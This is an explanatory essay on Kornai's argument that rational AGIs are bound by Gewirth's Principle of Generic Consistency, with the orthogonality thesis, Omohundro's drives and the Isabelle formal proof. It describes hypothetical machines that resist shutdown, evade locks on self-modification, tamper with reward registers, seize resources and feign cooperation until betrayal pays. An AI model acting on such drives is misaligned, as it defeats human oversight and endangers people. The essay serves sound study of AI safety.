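# András Kornai's rationalist ethics for AGI and the orthogonality thesis

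## What Bostrom and Omohundro claim about intelligent machines

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a sufficiently rational machine must also be moral. The question usually comes up about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least human-level ability across most kinds of task. If reason alone leads to morality, a machine that reasons well enough will respect people even if nobody designed it to; otherwise, even a brilliant machine could have no regard for them.

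András Kornai, a Hungarian mathematical linguist, argued in *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014) that any machine able to reason and act on purposes must accept a moral principle that the American philosopher Alan Gewirth claimed to derive from agency alone. Kornai's claim holds only if Gewirth's argument is conclusive and the machine can follow it.

Kornai presented the paper at AGI-Impacts, a conference in Oxford in December 2012. It appeared in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014 and again as a book chapter in 2016. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. According to Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the editorial for the journal's special issue, Bostrom was one of the conference's two academic organisers and Omohundro gave a keynote. Kornai said he aimed to stave off "some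 of the worst consequences" of a thesis that Bostrom had published earlier in 2012.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's thesis concerns final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Instrumental goals are things it wants only as a means to something else. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit a friend, the visit is her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. If the friend offers to drive over instead, she stops wanting the ticket.

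In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and final goals as axes at right angles on a graph, where an agent's place on one doesn't limit its place on the other. His reason is that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal, so the same skills would help an agent cure a disease or spread it.

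The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its future light cone, the region of space and time that its actions can reach. It could understand metallurgy, markets and human psychology better than any person does. It could also know that people object to its plans, but it would treat their objections only as facts to plan around. Bostrom thought that simple goals like this one would be easier to build into a machine than human values. He suggested that people find such minds hard to believe in because they judge by the human minds they know. Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, for example, seem vastly different, but they are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

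The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom noted that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence. He also conceded that some combinations of intelligence and goals fail. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated set of motives. A goal must also be connected to how an agent makes decisions to count as that agent's goal, and this connection may require some intelligence. Some pairings would also be unstable, since a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions are all extreme cases, and none gives any reason to think that an agent would abandon a goal like making paperclips as it became more intelligent.

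A very intelligent machine might abandon its original goal if it discovered what is good and therefore wanted to do it. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, would have rejected the last step because he held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom welcomed this support for the orthogonality thesis but did not want to depend on it, so he described three ways the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might have a constitution so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and still pursue whatever goal its builders gave it.

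Bostrom sketched these agents as possibilities and did not show how to build any of them. But an agent that never acquires the motivating beliefs bears directly on Kornai's claim, which covers only machines that can follow Gewirth's argument. A machine might plan very well without ever becoming able to follow that argument.

### Intelligence and rationality

Bostrom made his claim about intelligence and deliberately avoided making it about rationality. He used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Some philosophers think a rational agent needs more than this skill, because certain preferences are irrational in themselves, however cleverly the agent pursues them.

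His example comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagined a man who cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, except those on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he always chooses agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no theory about Tuesdays to explain this indifference, which is just a fact about him.

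Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no stand on that, because his argument requires only that the man could be intelligent. He could be superb at planning how to get what he prefers, moving every painful operation to a Tuesday and persuading the hospital to accommodate him.

Bostrom then extended the point to morality, in a passage that anticipates ethical rationalism, the view that reason alone can establish moral principles that bind every rational agent. He argued that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if there are objective moral facts, any fully rational agent would grasp them, and anyone who fully grasps them must be moved to act on them. An agent might have flawless instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or for a full understanding of the moral facts. He thought instrumental rationality was what to study to predict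 a machine's behavior, because a system that falls short of a philosopher's standard of reason may still be very powerful.

So Gewirth could be right about rational agents and Bostrom about intelligent ones. This makes the orthogonality thesis hard to refute, though partly because it defines intelligence narrowly. The reply works only if a machine can plan well without the missing faculty. But Kornai also defines rationality narrowly, as the ability to reason about the consequences of one's own actions and those of others, which is close to what Bostrom calls intelligence. If Gewirth's argument needs nothing more than this, a machine that is intelligent in Bostrom's sense may already have every faculty the argument requires.

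### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine that doesn't care about people can't be assumed to leave them alone, even if it only wants to play chess. He posted the paper in November 2007 and published it in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in February 2008. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain drives whatever their goals. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for careful designers to prevent them. His running example was a chess-playing robot, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008, uses the robot to explain the argument.

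Omohundro starts with self-improvement. If the robot finds a faster algorithm and installs it, every later game benefits, so few other actions help as much. Changing itself is also unusually risky, because a botched change could spoil every later game. The robot therefore has reason to study its own workings closely before changing them. Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid self-modification. If they lock the robot out of its own code, it has reason to look for a way around the lock. If they give it a kind of revulsion at rewriting itself, it could build a second machine to do the forbidden computations.

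The next drive is towards rational behaviour in the economist's sense. Real agents have goals that compete. A robot that also plays checkers has to decide how much time each game deserves, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is, settles the matter. The robot can then rate each action $a$ by its expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

which multiplies the utility $U$ of each possible outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. Omohundro appealed to a theorem of microeconomics according to which an agent must behave as if it maximises some such quantity, or else be open to losing resources for nothing. His illustration is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If each trip costs $100, then three trips take the agent back to where it started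 with $300 less, although by its own lights every trip was an improvement. Competitors and natural selection punish flaws like this only when somebody is exploiting them. A machine that inspects its own design could remove them in advance.

A machine with a utility function has reason to protect it. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist changes its goal to burning them. The original agent would see this change as a catastrophe, because its future self would work against everything it now values. He allowed some exceptions. For instance, an agent might give itself a taste for costly revenge and let its enemies know, to deter attacks.

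The machine's measure of its own success also needs protection, and whether the machine protects it depends a great deal on how the designers word the goal. The chess robot will have a register that counts its wins. If the designers have told it to make that number as large as possible, it can just increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and ignored food. A robot whose goal is to win actual games would gain nothing by changing the number, and it would have reason to guard the register against corruption.

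Self-protection has attracted the most argument of these drives, and its logic is the simplest. A chess robot wins no games while it is switched off. Suppose it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and each win is worth one unit of utility. Accepting shutdown is then worth 0, while an attempt to prevent it with a 10 percent chance of success is worth 100, minus any utility lost in making it. The robot can therefore prefer the attempt without fearing death. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a single conditional sentence about chess and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends. He complained that very smart adults were still arguing vociferously against it.

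Finally, having more resources, meaning space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), helps with almost any goal. Using them efficiently helps too, since the robot can use what it saves on one task for another. A chess robot could play better with more computers, and it could buy them with money. Its goal of playing chess includes no concern for people who might get hurt, and Müller reports that Omohundro, in the paper based on his Oxford keynote, extended this reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks.

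The argument assumes a machine that has goals, can foresee the effects of its actions, and picks the actions that best serve its goals. Omohundro meant it to apply whether the machine uses neural networks or theorem provers, as long as it is powerful enough to find these strategies and use them successfully.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom adopted the underlying idea but stated it more cautiously. In his instrumental convergence thesis, he argued that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

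Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower may sometimes resist. People fill out their tax returns because not doing so would get in the way of most other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. He thought an AI would pursue its instrumental goals for the same kind of reason.

Bostrom also disagreed with Omohundro on some details. Agents with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that expects to meet no bookmakers, or that never bets, has little reason to fix every inconsistency. Survival also matters less than it seems to, because a program that can copy itself need not care what happens to any one copy, provided that something with the same final goals carries on.

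Bostrom argued that even an agent with a modest goal could keep finding uses for more resources. His example is an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, an agent that maximises expected utility could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each one meets the specifications. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as testing doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about. Bostrom accepted that agents might not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if they had no easy way to expand or faced equally powerful rivals.

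Together, the two theses imply that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous even if its goal seems harmless. If Bostrom is right about orthogonality, such a machine need not be benevolent, and its only final goal could be to calculate the decimals of pi. The convergence thesis implies that this machine would have a use for nearly everything, since more matter and energy mean more computers and more digits, and that people who might switch it off would be a threat to the calculation. The machine might still behave very well for a long time, because cooperating with people may be the best way to get more digits while it depends on them for electricity and repairs. Bostrom warned that such good conduct is only instrumental. If the machine ever came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating with it, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

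## Kornai's argument that rational machines are bound by morality

### The method of bounds

Some tasks are impossible for any machine, however intelligent. One is squaring the circle, which means using only a ruler and compass to draw a square with the same area as a given circle. If the circle's radius is 1, the square's sides must be $\sqrt{\pi}$ long. A ruler and compass can produce only lengths obtained from whole numbers by arithmetic and repeated square roots, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a property of π that implies $\sqrt{\pi}$ is not one of these lengths.

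Kornai used the example of squaring the circle to show that people can know some things about a machine without knowing its goals or its design. An AGI whose main goal was to square the circle would fail even if it could rewrite its own code and run on a quantum computer. He hoped to find a proof that would similarly limit how AGIs treat people, whatever their utility functions.

He called this approach the method of bounds, and its principle is to give up precision in return for reliability. Suppose someone wants to keep the best 500 of 1,000 books, and a computer can compare a billion selections per second. There are $2^{1000}$ possible selections of any size, from no books to all of them. Of the 1,001 possible sizes, 500 has the most selections, so the number of ways to keep 500 books is at least

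$$\frac{2^{1000}}{1001} > 10^{298}.$$

The computer would therefore need more than $10^{289}$ seconds, far longer than the estimated lifetime of the universe. This lower bound is enough to show that the search is hopeless, although the exact number is much harder to calculate. Kornai similarly wanted only to rule out the worst outcomes, not to predict what an AGI would do or work out what morality requires in every situation.

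### How reliable a safeguard must be

In an appendix, Kornai estimated how rarely an AGI would have to make a fatal mistake to count as safe. He borrowed a rule from the design of radioactive equipment, which should emit much less radiation than people already get from nature. His natural background was mass extinction. There have been five big ones in the past half billion years, or about one every $10^8$ years. He then imagined an AGI with its finger on a button that would wipe out humanity, and treated every logical operation as a chance to press it by mistake. If the AGI performs at most $10^{56}$ operations a year, the number it performs between one natural extinction and the next is at most

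$$10^{8}\times 10^{56}=10^{64}.$$

To be no more dangerous than nature, it can fail at most once in $10^{64}$ operations. Any safety margin makes the limit stricter.

His ceiling of $10^{56}$ operations a year is too high. It assumes that a processor can perform at most one operation per Planck time (about $5.4\times10^{-44}$ seconds), which gives roughly $6\times10^{50}$ operations a year, so the limit should be about one failure in $6\times10^{58}$. The error makes little difference to his argument, because even a gigahertz processor, which he credited with about $10^{17}$ operations a year, could fail only once in $10^{25}$.

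Kornai compared these numbers with the precision of physics. Physicists know one property of the electron to about one part in $10^{12}$, but they know most constants to only nine or ten digits, and each further digit takes at least two decades. He concluded that no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. The comparison is rough, because a measurement's precision is different from a safeguard's failure rate. Safeguards can also back each other up. If five independent safeguards each fail once in $10^{13}$ operations, all five fail together only once in $10^{65}$. But real safeguards are seldom independent, and an AGI clever enough to defeat one might defeat the others in the same way.

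Mathematics as people practise it isn't reliable enough either. Kornai described three errors that had gone unnoticed for years and assumed that mathematicians and physicists had published at most three million papers, which gives at least one error per million papers. Long proofs worried him most. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, fills about 20,000 pages. He imagined a bet in which people who believe the proof enter a room with as many friends as they can persuade to join them and push a button. Everyone in the room gets $100 if the proof is correct and dies if it isn't. He expected few people to accept, but he thought nearly everyone who knew the proof of the first Sylow theorem, a basic result in the same field, would see the same bet on that proof as easy money. Many people can check that proof, and two people took only two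 weeks to write it out for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

So Kornai wanted a moral principle with a proof simple enough to trust and checked by a computer. The argument he chose is much longer than Sylow's. Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) sets it out in full over 380 pages, and a skeleton version by the philosopher Deryck Beyleveld takes 60. Kornai chose it because he knew of no other argument for such a principle that didn't rely on premises lacking empirical evidence.

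### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth argued from the point of view of a prospective purposive agent (PPA), a being that acts, or can come to act, voluntarily for purposes of its own. He didn't assume that this agent cares about anyone else. Kornai picked out seven steps and kept their numbers from Beyleveld's summary, so the numbering has gaps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* uses a burglar as an example of an agent, and he is a good test of the argument because he starts with no respect for other people's rights.

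In step 1, the burglar accepts that he is breaking into a house voluntarily and for a purpose, to steal some jewellery. In step 2, he accepts that this purpose is good, but only in the sense that he thinks it worth achieving. He can think so even if he knows that burglary is wrong.

Step 3 is that the burglar needs freedom and well-being to act at all, as does a mountaineer, though the two need different equipment. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour by unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health and food, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds whatever people need to keep and expand their ability to act, such as education and safety from theft. Step 4 is that the burglar must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, which he needs whatever his purpose is, because he wants to succeed and can't expect to without them.

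In step 5, the burglar claims a right to freedom and well-being. This is a claim right, meaning that other people have a duty not to interfere. Gewirth argued that the burglar would contradict himself by denying this right, because he would be accepting that other people may take away what he has just held he must have. So he must hold that other people ought not to interfere, which Gewirth equated with claiming a right. Critics can reply that needing something badly doesn't commit anyone to thinking that others owe it to them. Even if Gewirth is right, the burglar has so far claimed a right only for himself, to protect his own interests.

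Gewirth extended the right to other people by arguing that the burglar's claim rests on his being an agent with purposes. The burglar would have to make the same claim even if he were neither clever nor strong. The owner of the house is also an agent with purposes, so the burglar must accept that other PPAs have a right to their freedom and well-being (step 9), and therefore that every PPA does (step 13). If he refuses, he is holding both that being an agent is enough to have the right and that it isn't. He can still take the jewellery, but he can't justify taking it without contradicting himself.

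Gewirth called the resulting rule the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC). It tells agents to respect "the generic rights of your recipients as well as of yourself". The recipients are those an action affects, and the generic rights are the rights to freedom and well-being. Strictly speaking, the argument concludes only that every rational agent must accept these rights, and leaves open whether anyone really has them. That is enough for Kornai, who only needs the machine to accept them.

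A machine can take the burglar's place at every step. A paperclip maximiser treats paperclips as worth making, and it can't make them unless it keeps running and controls its own actions. If Gewirth is right and the machine can follow his argument, it has to respect people's freedom and well-being even though its utility function mentions only paperclips. Kornai thought that if the argument failed for machines, it would probably fail near the start. A loose coalition of AGIs might deny that it has a single "I" to hold the purpose in step 1. A superintelligence might also have good reasons to reject ordinary assumptions about time, actions and purposes.

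### How the guarantee could fail

Kornai didn't think the PGC would make AGIs work for humanity's benefit or preserve human values. He reduced it to the medical maxim "first, do no harm", and thought this was about as much as anyone could reasonably expect from autonomous beings. Gewirth's version also requires agents to help people who can't secure freedom and well-being by themselves, if the agents can do so without comparable loss to themselves. The ban on harm is enough for Kornai's purpose, because a machine that obeys it won't exterminate anyone.

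The guarantee is far weaker than a failure rate of one in $10^{64}$. Kornai conceded that releasing an AGI is no less risky than raising another human being, who might turn out to be a Gandhi or a dictator. He also discussed ways the plan could fail even if Gewirth's argument is flawless.

A machine might accept the PGC without recognising humans as PPAs. Most people poison termites without a qualm, and throughout history people have denied their opponents' rights by calling them subhuman. In an undated interview with Emerj, *To Get Real with Artificial Intelligence, Take Off the Hollywood Fear Goggles*, Kornai contrasted a colony of ants in a yard with the prisoners at Folsom in California who rioted in the 1970s. The prisoners wrote a list of demands, including an end to the use of tear gas when guards moved them into their cells. Most people sympathise with the prisoners but would readily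 kill the ants. Kornai was working at the time on a mathematical theory of empathy that would let an algorithm distinguish such cases.

His 2014 paper also suggests that people could treat each other better, because a higher intelligence has little reason to look kindly on a species that lets its own members starve. Another suggestion is that designers could build the ability to recognise PPAs so deeply into an AGI that the AGI wouldn't want to lose it. Kornai was thinking of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. About 13 percent of one motor region in monkeys seems to work this way, and few people would agree to give up that much of their brain. A proof that every PPA must be able to recognise others would be best, but he didn't see how to construct one. This gap is serious because whether something is an agent is partly a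 question of evidence, so a machine could get it wrong even if its moral principle were as certain as Sylow's theorem.

A machine might also accept the proof and ignore it. This makes immorality different from squaring the circle, which no machine can do, whatever it believes or wants. A machine could harm someone while accepting that it shouldn't, just as people eat cheesecake when they know they shouldn't. Kornai admitted that the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild". He answered that an agent able to follow Gewirth can also reflect on its compulsions and override them. If a compulsion is too strong to override, he considered the machine an instrument rather than an agent, and held its creator responsible. Holding the creator responsible doesn't protect people from the machine. Kornai thought it very unlikely that anyone could build AGIs free of inner conflict, and he called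 for research on self-deception in both people and machines.

Finally, the proof is only as reliable as the logic behind it. Gewirth wanted his conclusions to hold necessarily, so a formal version needs modal logic, which adds rules about necessity and possibility to ordinary logic. Some of these rules are controversial, and a machine could escape the PGC by rejecting a rule that the proof depends on.

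### The "son of Lindström" theorem

Kornai hoped that another theorem would show that this escape limits what a machine can prove. He called it "son of Lindström", after the logician Per Lindström, who proved that no logic can be stronger than first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", without losing one of two useful properties. Kornai's theorem would compare deductive systems, which are sets of rules for proving things. In his terms, a system $X$ is ahead of a system $Y$ on some matter if $X$ can prove more about it. If someone had formalised Gewirth's argument in $Y$, the theorem would establish that no system $X$ can be ahead of $Y$ unless $X$ also proves the PGC.

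If machines that can prove more also compete better, those that accept the PGC would have an evolutionary advantage over those that don't. They could then restrain a machine like Attila the Hun, Kornai's example of an intelligent agent who would have struggled to follow Gewirth's argument. Omohundro's drives would also favour morality, because a machine seeking power would want the strongest logic available.

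Kornai didn't prove the theorem, and he described his remarks as speculative. The theorem is also hard to state in a useful form. If being ahead of $Y$ means proving everything that $Y$ proves and something more, the theorem is trivially true, since $Y$ proves the PGC. But a machine that wants to avoid the PGC would look for a system that leaves it out and is better at something else, such as engineering. To rule this out, someone would have to show that a machine always loses an ability it needs when it gives up the PGC. Kornai wrote that even without the theorem, a formal version of Gewirth's argument would help people design AGIs that submit to ethical reasoning voluntarily. Until people were satisfied that AGIs were safe to release, he wanted to keep them inside theorem provers, programs that search for proofs.

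### "Safety without alignment"

In *Safety without alignment* (2023), Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori turned that last idea into a research plan, which they presented as an alternative to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Two other researchers had formalised Gewirth's argument on a computer four years earlier.

Their main objection to alignment was that it has no clear target. People disagree about values, and Kornai and colleagues thought that reconciling the world's ethical systems would take decades, if not centuries. They also doubted that human values would suit machines. People protect life so strongly partly because nobody can restart a dead person, but a program can run again from a copy. This second objection is weaker, because alignment is meant to protect human lives, which still can't be restored from a copy.

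Kornai and colleagues also argued that external constraints weaken as a machine gets better at avoiding them. Kornai had made a similar point about lying a year earlier in *Deception by default*, where he argued that even a machine that never states a falsehood can mislead people by leaving things out. Kornai and colleagues wanted safety to depend on something that grows stronger as the machine improves, and they chose its ability to reason. They also thought it unethical to design intelligent beings as slaves.

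Kornai and colleagues planned to combine a trained system, such as a language model, with a theorem prover. The trained system would supply something like drives and hunches, and the prover would supply strict deduction. They suspected that ethical behaviour might require a principle like the PGC to overrule the passions, whereas Hume thought that reason is the slave of the passions. They didn't know which part should control the other, so they proposed to try different designs in a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. The AI could act there only through theorem provers, so it could output nothing except verified proofs and couldn't manufacture paperclips. They would restrict what it could read from the internet and translate the signals between its parts into words that people could understand. But they also considered giving it control over some of its computer's memory, and admitted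 that they lacked the security expertise to say how to do this safely.

Developers would measure their progress on four series of tasks:

- **Formulas:** the AI learns what logical formulas mean by simplifying them, rewriting them and predicting which ones follow from others.
- **Word problems:** it translates problems in ordinary English into formal language and solves them. They range from primary-school arithmetic to the International Mathematical Olympiad.
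- **Theorem proving:** it proves known theorems and discovers new formulas, starting with nineteenth-century mathematics and working up to the hardest problems for automated provers.
- **Moral reasoning:** it translates moral problems into a logic of duties and permissions and reasons about them.

Moral problems have no generally accepted solutions. Kornai and colleagues suggested starting with established guidelines in fields such as medicine. Where ethicists disagree about which of two principles matters more, as they do about abortion, the AI would prove what follows from each ranking. This is a sensible way to test reasoning, but somebody still has to choose the ranking before the AI can act on it. The proposal therefore faces the same objection about disagreement that they raised against alignment.

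They also wanted any AI to be able to reason about certain hard problems before anyone deployed it widely, including how to act safely when people make mistakes. They had asked ChatGPT for a script that deletes every file in one folder that also appears in another, and they pointed out that a user who enters the same folder twice could lose everything. They called the script otherwise correct, but it compares the files' full locations as well as their names, so it would usually delete nothing when given two separate folders. Their mistake supports their view that safety takes more than a plausible explanation of what a program does.

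AI developers often speak of an alignment tax, the performance or money they give up to make a system safer. Kornai and colleagues instead promised a "safety dividend", because a more rational machine would be both more capable and safer. This dividend depends on the machine acting on the PGC once it understands the proof. They described such machines, which would find the principle too compelling to depart from, as a long-term goal.

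Kornai has since published mostly on language, but he returned to Gewirth in a Hungarian talk about lying on 10 December 2025. The slides for the talk, *Se non è vero, è ben trovato* (Kornai 2025), credit ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking, working from his prompts, though he wrote on the last slide that he considered the talk his own. His main example was Abraham, who tells Isaac that God will provide a lamb for the sacrifice, although he has been ordered to sacrifice Isaac. On one reading, Abraham deceives himself as well as his son, and becomes an automaton that carries out another's command without thinking. Kornai rejected any standpoint that overrides reason and permits contradictions. He repeated that the PGC applies to every being that admits it can reason and set its own goals, including AGIs, but he no longer made this conditional on Gewirth's argument proving conclusive.

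## How the paper was received and what the formal proof showed

### Early reactions

The first online discussion of the paper was about its numbers. Late in 2012, a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, posted long excerpts from Kornai's conference draft. The excerpts covered the safety estimate, the errors in published mathematics and the case for computer-checked proofs, but left out Gewirth's argument.

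The draft allowed an AGI about one failure in $10^{63}$ operations. One commenter thought Kornai had misunderstood why extinction matters, because he ignored the generations who would never be born. Another wrote that anyone who felt $10^{63}$ times surer of one thing than another must be overconfident. Someone asked who would prove the theorem provers correct, and got the tentative answer that Coq is short and that other short programs had checked it.

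The most useful comment was about computer chips. If falling trees destroy one laptop in a million, the average transistor has a one-in-a-million chance of being crushed. If transistors failed independently at that rate, every laptop with a billion transistors would have about a thousand broken ones, but 999,999 laptops in a million escape unharmed. Kornai treated each operation as a separate chance of disaster, so his limit may be much too strict if errors cluster in a few badly built machines. Even so, one such machine could be enough to cause the disaster.

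*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a long survey of ideas for making AGI safe, includes a paragraph on Kornai's proposal. Sotala and Yampolskiy grouped it with proposals that look for traits a machine would keep under intense competition and that would make it treat people well. They objected that the best strategy in evolution is to appear cooperative and cheat when nobody can punish the cheating. Equals benefit from cooperating, but a group of powerful AGIs could cooperate with each other and exploit everyone else. They concluded that this approach might not even keep humans alive.

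Their objection weakens Kornai's hope that moral machines would outcompete the others, but it doesn't affect Gewirth's argument, because Gewirth never claimed that respecting rights gives an agent an advantage. If Gewirth is right, a machine that exploits people contradicts itself, however powerful it is.

Kornai's paper reached a wider audience through the journal's special issue. Müller (2016), in *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the editorial for the book version, reported that readers downloaded the issue's papers about 20,000 times in the first year. He wrote that Kornai denies the orthogonality thesis because Kornai thinks a sufficiently rational and autonomous machine will necessarily come to understand what is moral. This summary leaves out Kornai's condition that Gewirth's argument must be conclusive. Müller also asked, without mentioning Kornai, whether anything can have goals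 if it can't feel pain or pleasure. If goals do require such feelings, a machine without them could never take the first step of Gewirth's argument, which requires a purpose.

In June 2026 the research index SciSpace listed 31 citations of Kornai's paper. Even this modest figure may be too high, because it includes a study of fossil diversity published years before the paper. The main response came from two logicians who turned Gewirth's argument into the formal proof Kornai had called for.

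### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller published the proof in an online archive in October 2018, as *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*. They wrote it for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant like Coq. They added a stronger version in April 2019 and explained their method in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019).

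Higher-order logic (HOL) allows general statements about properties and propositions as well as individuals. This suits an argument about what an agent needs for every possible purpose. But HOL has no built-in "ought" or "I", so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller defined both in it. They treated each sentence as true or false relative to a possible world and a point of view.

They expressed "ought" in a deontic logic, or logic of obligation, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. Its basic formula $O(\varphi\mid\sigma)$ means that $\varphi$ ought to be the case given $\sigma$. The logic can handle duties that arise from breaking another duty, such as the duty to apologise for a broken promise. Such duties cause paradoxes in simpler logics.

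Fuenmayor and Benzmüller interpreted "I" using the philosopher David Kaplan's theory of words whose reference depends on the speaker. The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. They thought Gewirth's conclusions were necessary in a similar way, because every agent has to accept them from its own point of view.

They wrote the definition of a claim right as a formula:

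$$\mathrm{Right}(a,\varphi)\;:=\;O\big(\text{nobody interferes with } a \text{ having } \varphi\big).$$

The 2018 theorem is that "I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being" is true from every PPA's point of view. The stronger theorem is that "Every PPA has a claim right to its freedom and well-being" is true from every point of view.

The proof follows Gewirth closely up to step 4, where the burglar accepts that his freedom and well-being are necessary goods. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller then spell out how he gets from there to a right. Something that is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case, so he ought to have freedom and well-being, and it ought to be possible for him to have them. This is possible exactly when nobody interferes, so it ought to be the case that nobody interferes, which by definition means he has a claim right. Nothing in this reasoning depends on who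 he is or what he wants to steal, so it applies to every PPA.

Isabelle verifies the proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second. The proof fits on a page, but it relies on nine axioms about agency, goodness, freedom and well-being, obligation and interference, in addition to the rules of the logic. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the program Nitpick to check that these axioms are consistent, since anything follows from contradictory axioms. Nitpick found a small imaginary situation in which all nine are true. It contains one individual and two possible worlds, because the axioms require that an agent can have freedom and well-being and can also lack them.

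### The premises they had to add

Some of the axioms come straight from Gewirth, such as the claim that an agent's purpose is good for that agent. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added others to make his argument valid. They called the problems they fixed minor, but their additions include the most disputable parts of the proof.

One new premise is that a necessary good carries an obligation to realise it, as long as this is possible:

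$$\Diamond\varphi\;\rightarrow\;O\big(\varphi\mid\Box\,\mathrm{Good}(a,\varphi)\big).$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "possibly", and $\Box$ means that something is true from every point of view, almost by definition. Without the $\Box$, the burglar's wish for the jewellery would be enough to create an obligation, since he also thinks stealing it is good. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller described their version as the weakest premise they could find.

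The proof still depends heavily on this premise. In the formal language, "good" always means good for someone, but "ought" isn't tied to anyone. The premise therefore moves from something the burglar values to something that ought to be so, without qualification. Gewirth's critics think his argument fails at this step.

The next addition is the principle that "ought" implies "ought to be able to". If a doctor ought to treat a patient, for example, it ought to be possible for her to get into the ward. Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" already follows from Carmo and Jones's logic, but the proof needs this further principle. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller pointed out that the added principle is close to Gewirth's wording, since he wrote that an agent with a duty ought to be free to carry it out.

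They also assumed that somebody interferes with a thing exactly when that thing is impossible. Successful interference does make a thing impossible, but a thing can be impossible without interference. A drought can make it impossible for a farmer to feed herself even if nobody has interfered with her. The fault looks repairable. The proof needs the false claim that impossibility implies interference only to establish that interference could happen, because Carmo and Jones count nothing as obligatory unless it could fail. A premise that somebody could interfere with any agent would also establish this.

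The last addition is that being a PPA is essential to an individual, so anyone who is a PPA from one point of view is a PPA from all of them. PPAs therefore recognise each other, at least in a formal sense. In the examples added in 2019, agents X and Y each count themselves as a PPA. Isabelle then proves that Y must count X as a PPA, accept X's right to freedom and well-being, and accept an obligation not to interfere with it.

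If X is a person and Y is a machine, this only appears to solve Kornai's problem of how machines would recognise people as agents. "Y counts X as a PPA" just means that the sentence "X is a PPA" is true from Y's point of view, and Y may never have noticed X. The examples also assume that X is a PPA. A real machine would have to work this out from what it sees, and the new premise wouldn't help it tell a prisoner from an ant.

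### What the theorem establishes

Isabelle guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms, not that the axioms are true. Sotala and Yampolskiy had drawn a warning from cryptography, where researchers proved many communication protocols secure but attackers later broke them. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions didn't match how people used the protocols.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose Gewirth's theory to show that a computer can handle a complicated ethical argument without oversimplifying it. They wrote that their aim was "not to defend or assess Gewirth's work in comparison to other approaches", and they said that the value of their work didn't depend on whether Kornai was right. Their proof makes Gewirth much easier to discuss, because critics can now name the axiom they reject instead of searching through 380 pages for a mistake.

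The result is also weaker than Kornai had hoped. He wanted to derive the PGC from logic alone. He expected the proof to use a logic of necessity rather than obligation, although elsewhere in the same paper he wrote that obligation would matter too. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller needed both a logic of obligation and their nine axioms.

The axioms give a machine an easier way to reject the PGC. A paperclip maximiser could deny that a necessary good ought to be realised and still keep every rule of deduction, along with all its mathematics and engineering. Gewirth thought that an agent who refused to claim its rights would contradict itself. The formal proof doesn't show this, because it assumes the premise that the maximiser denies. Kornai's "son of Lindström" theorem also becomes harder to prove, since a machine could give up the PGC without losing any skill that helps it compete.

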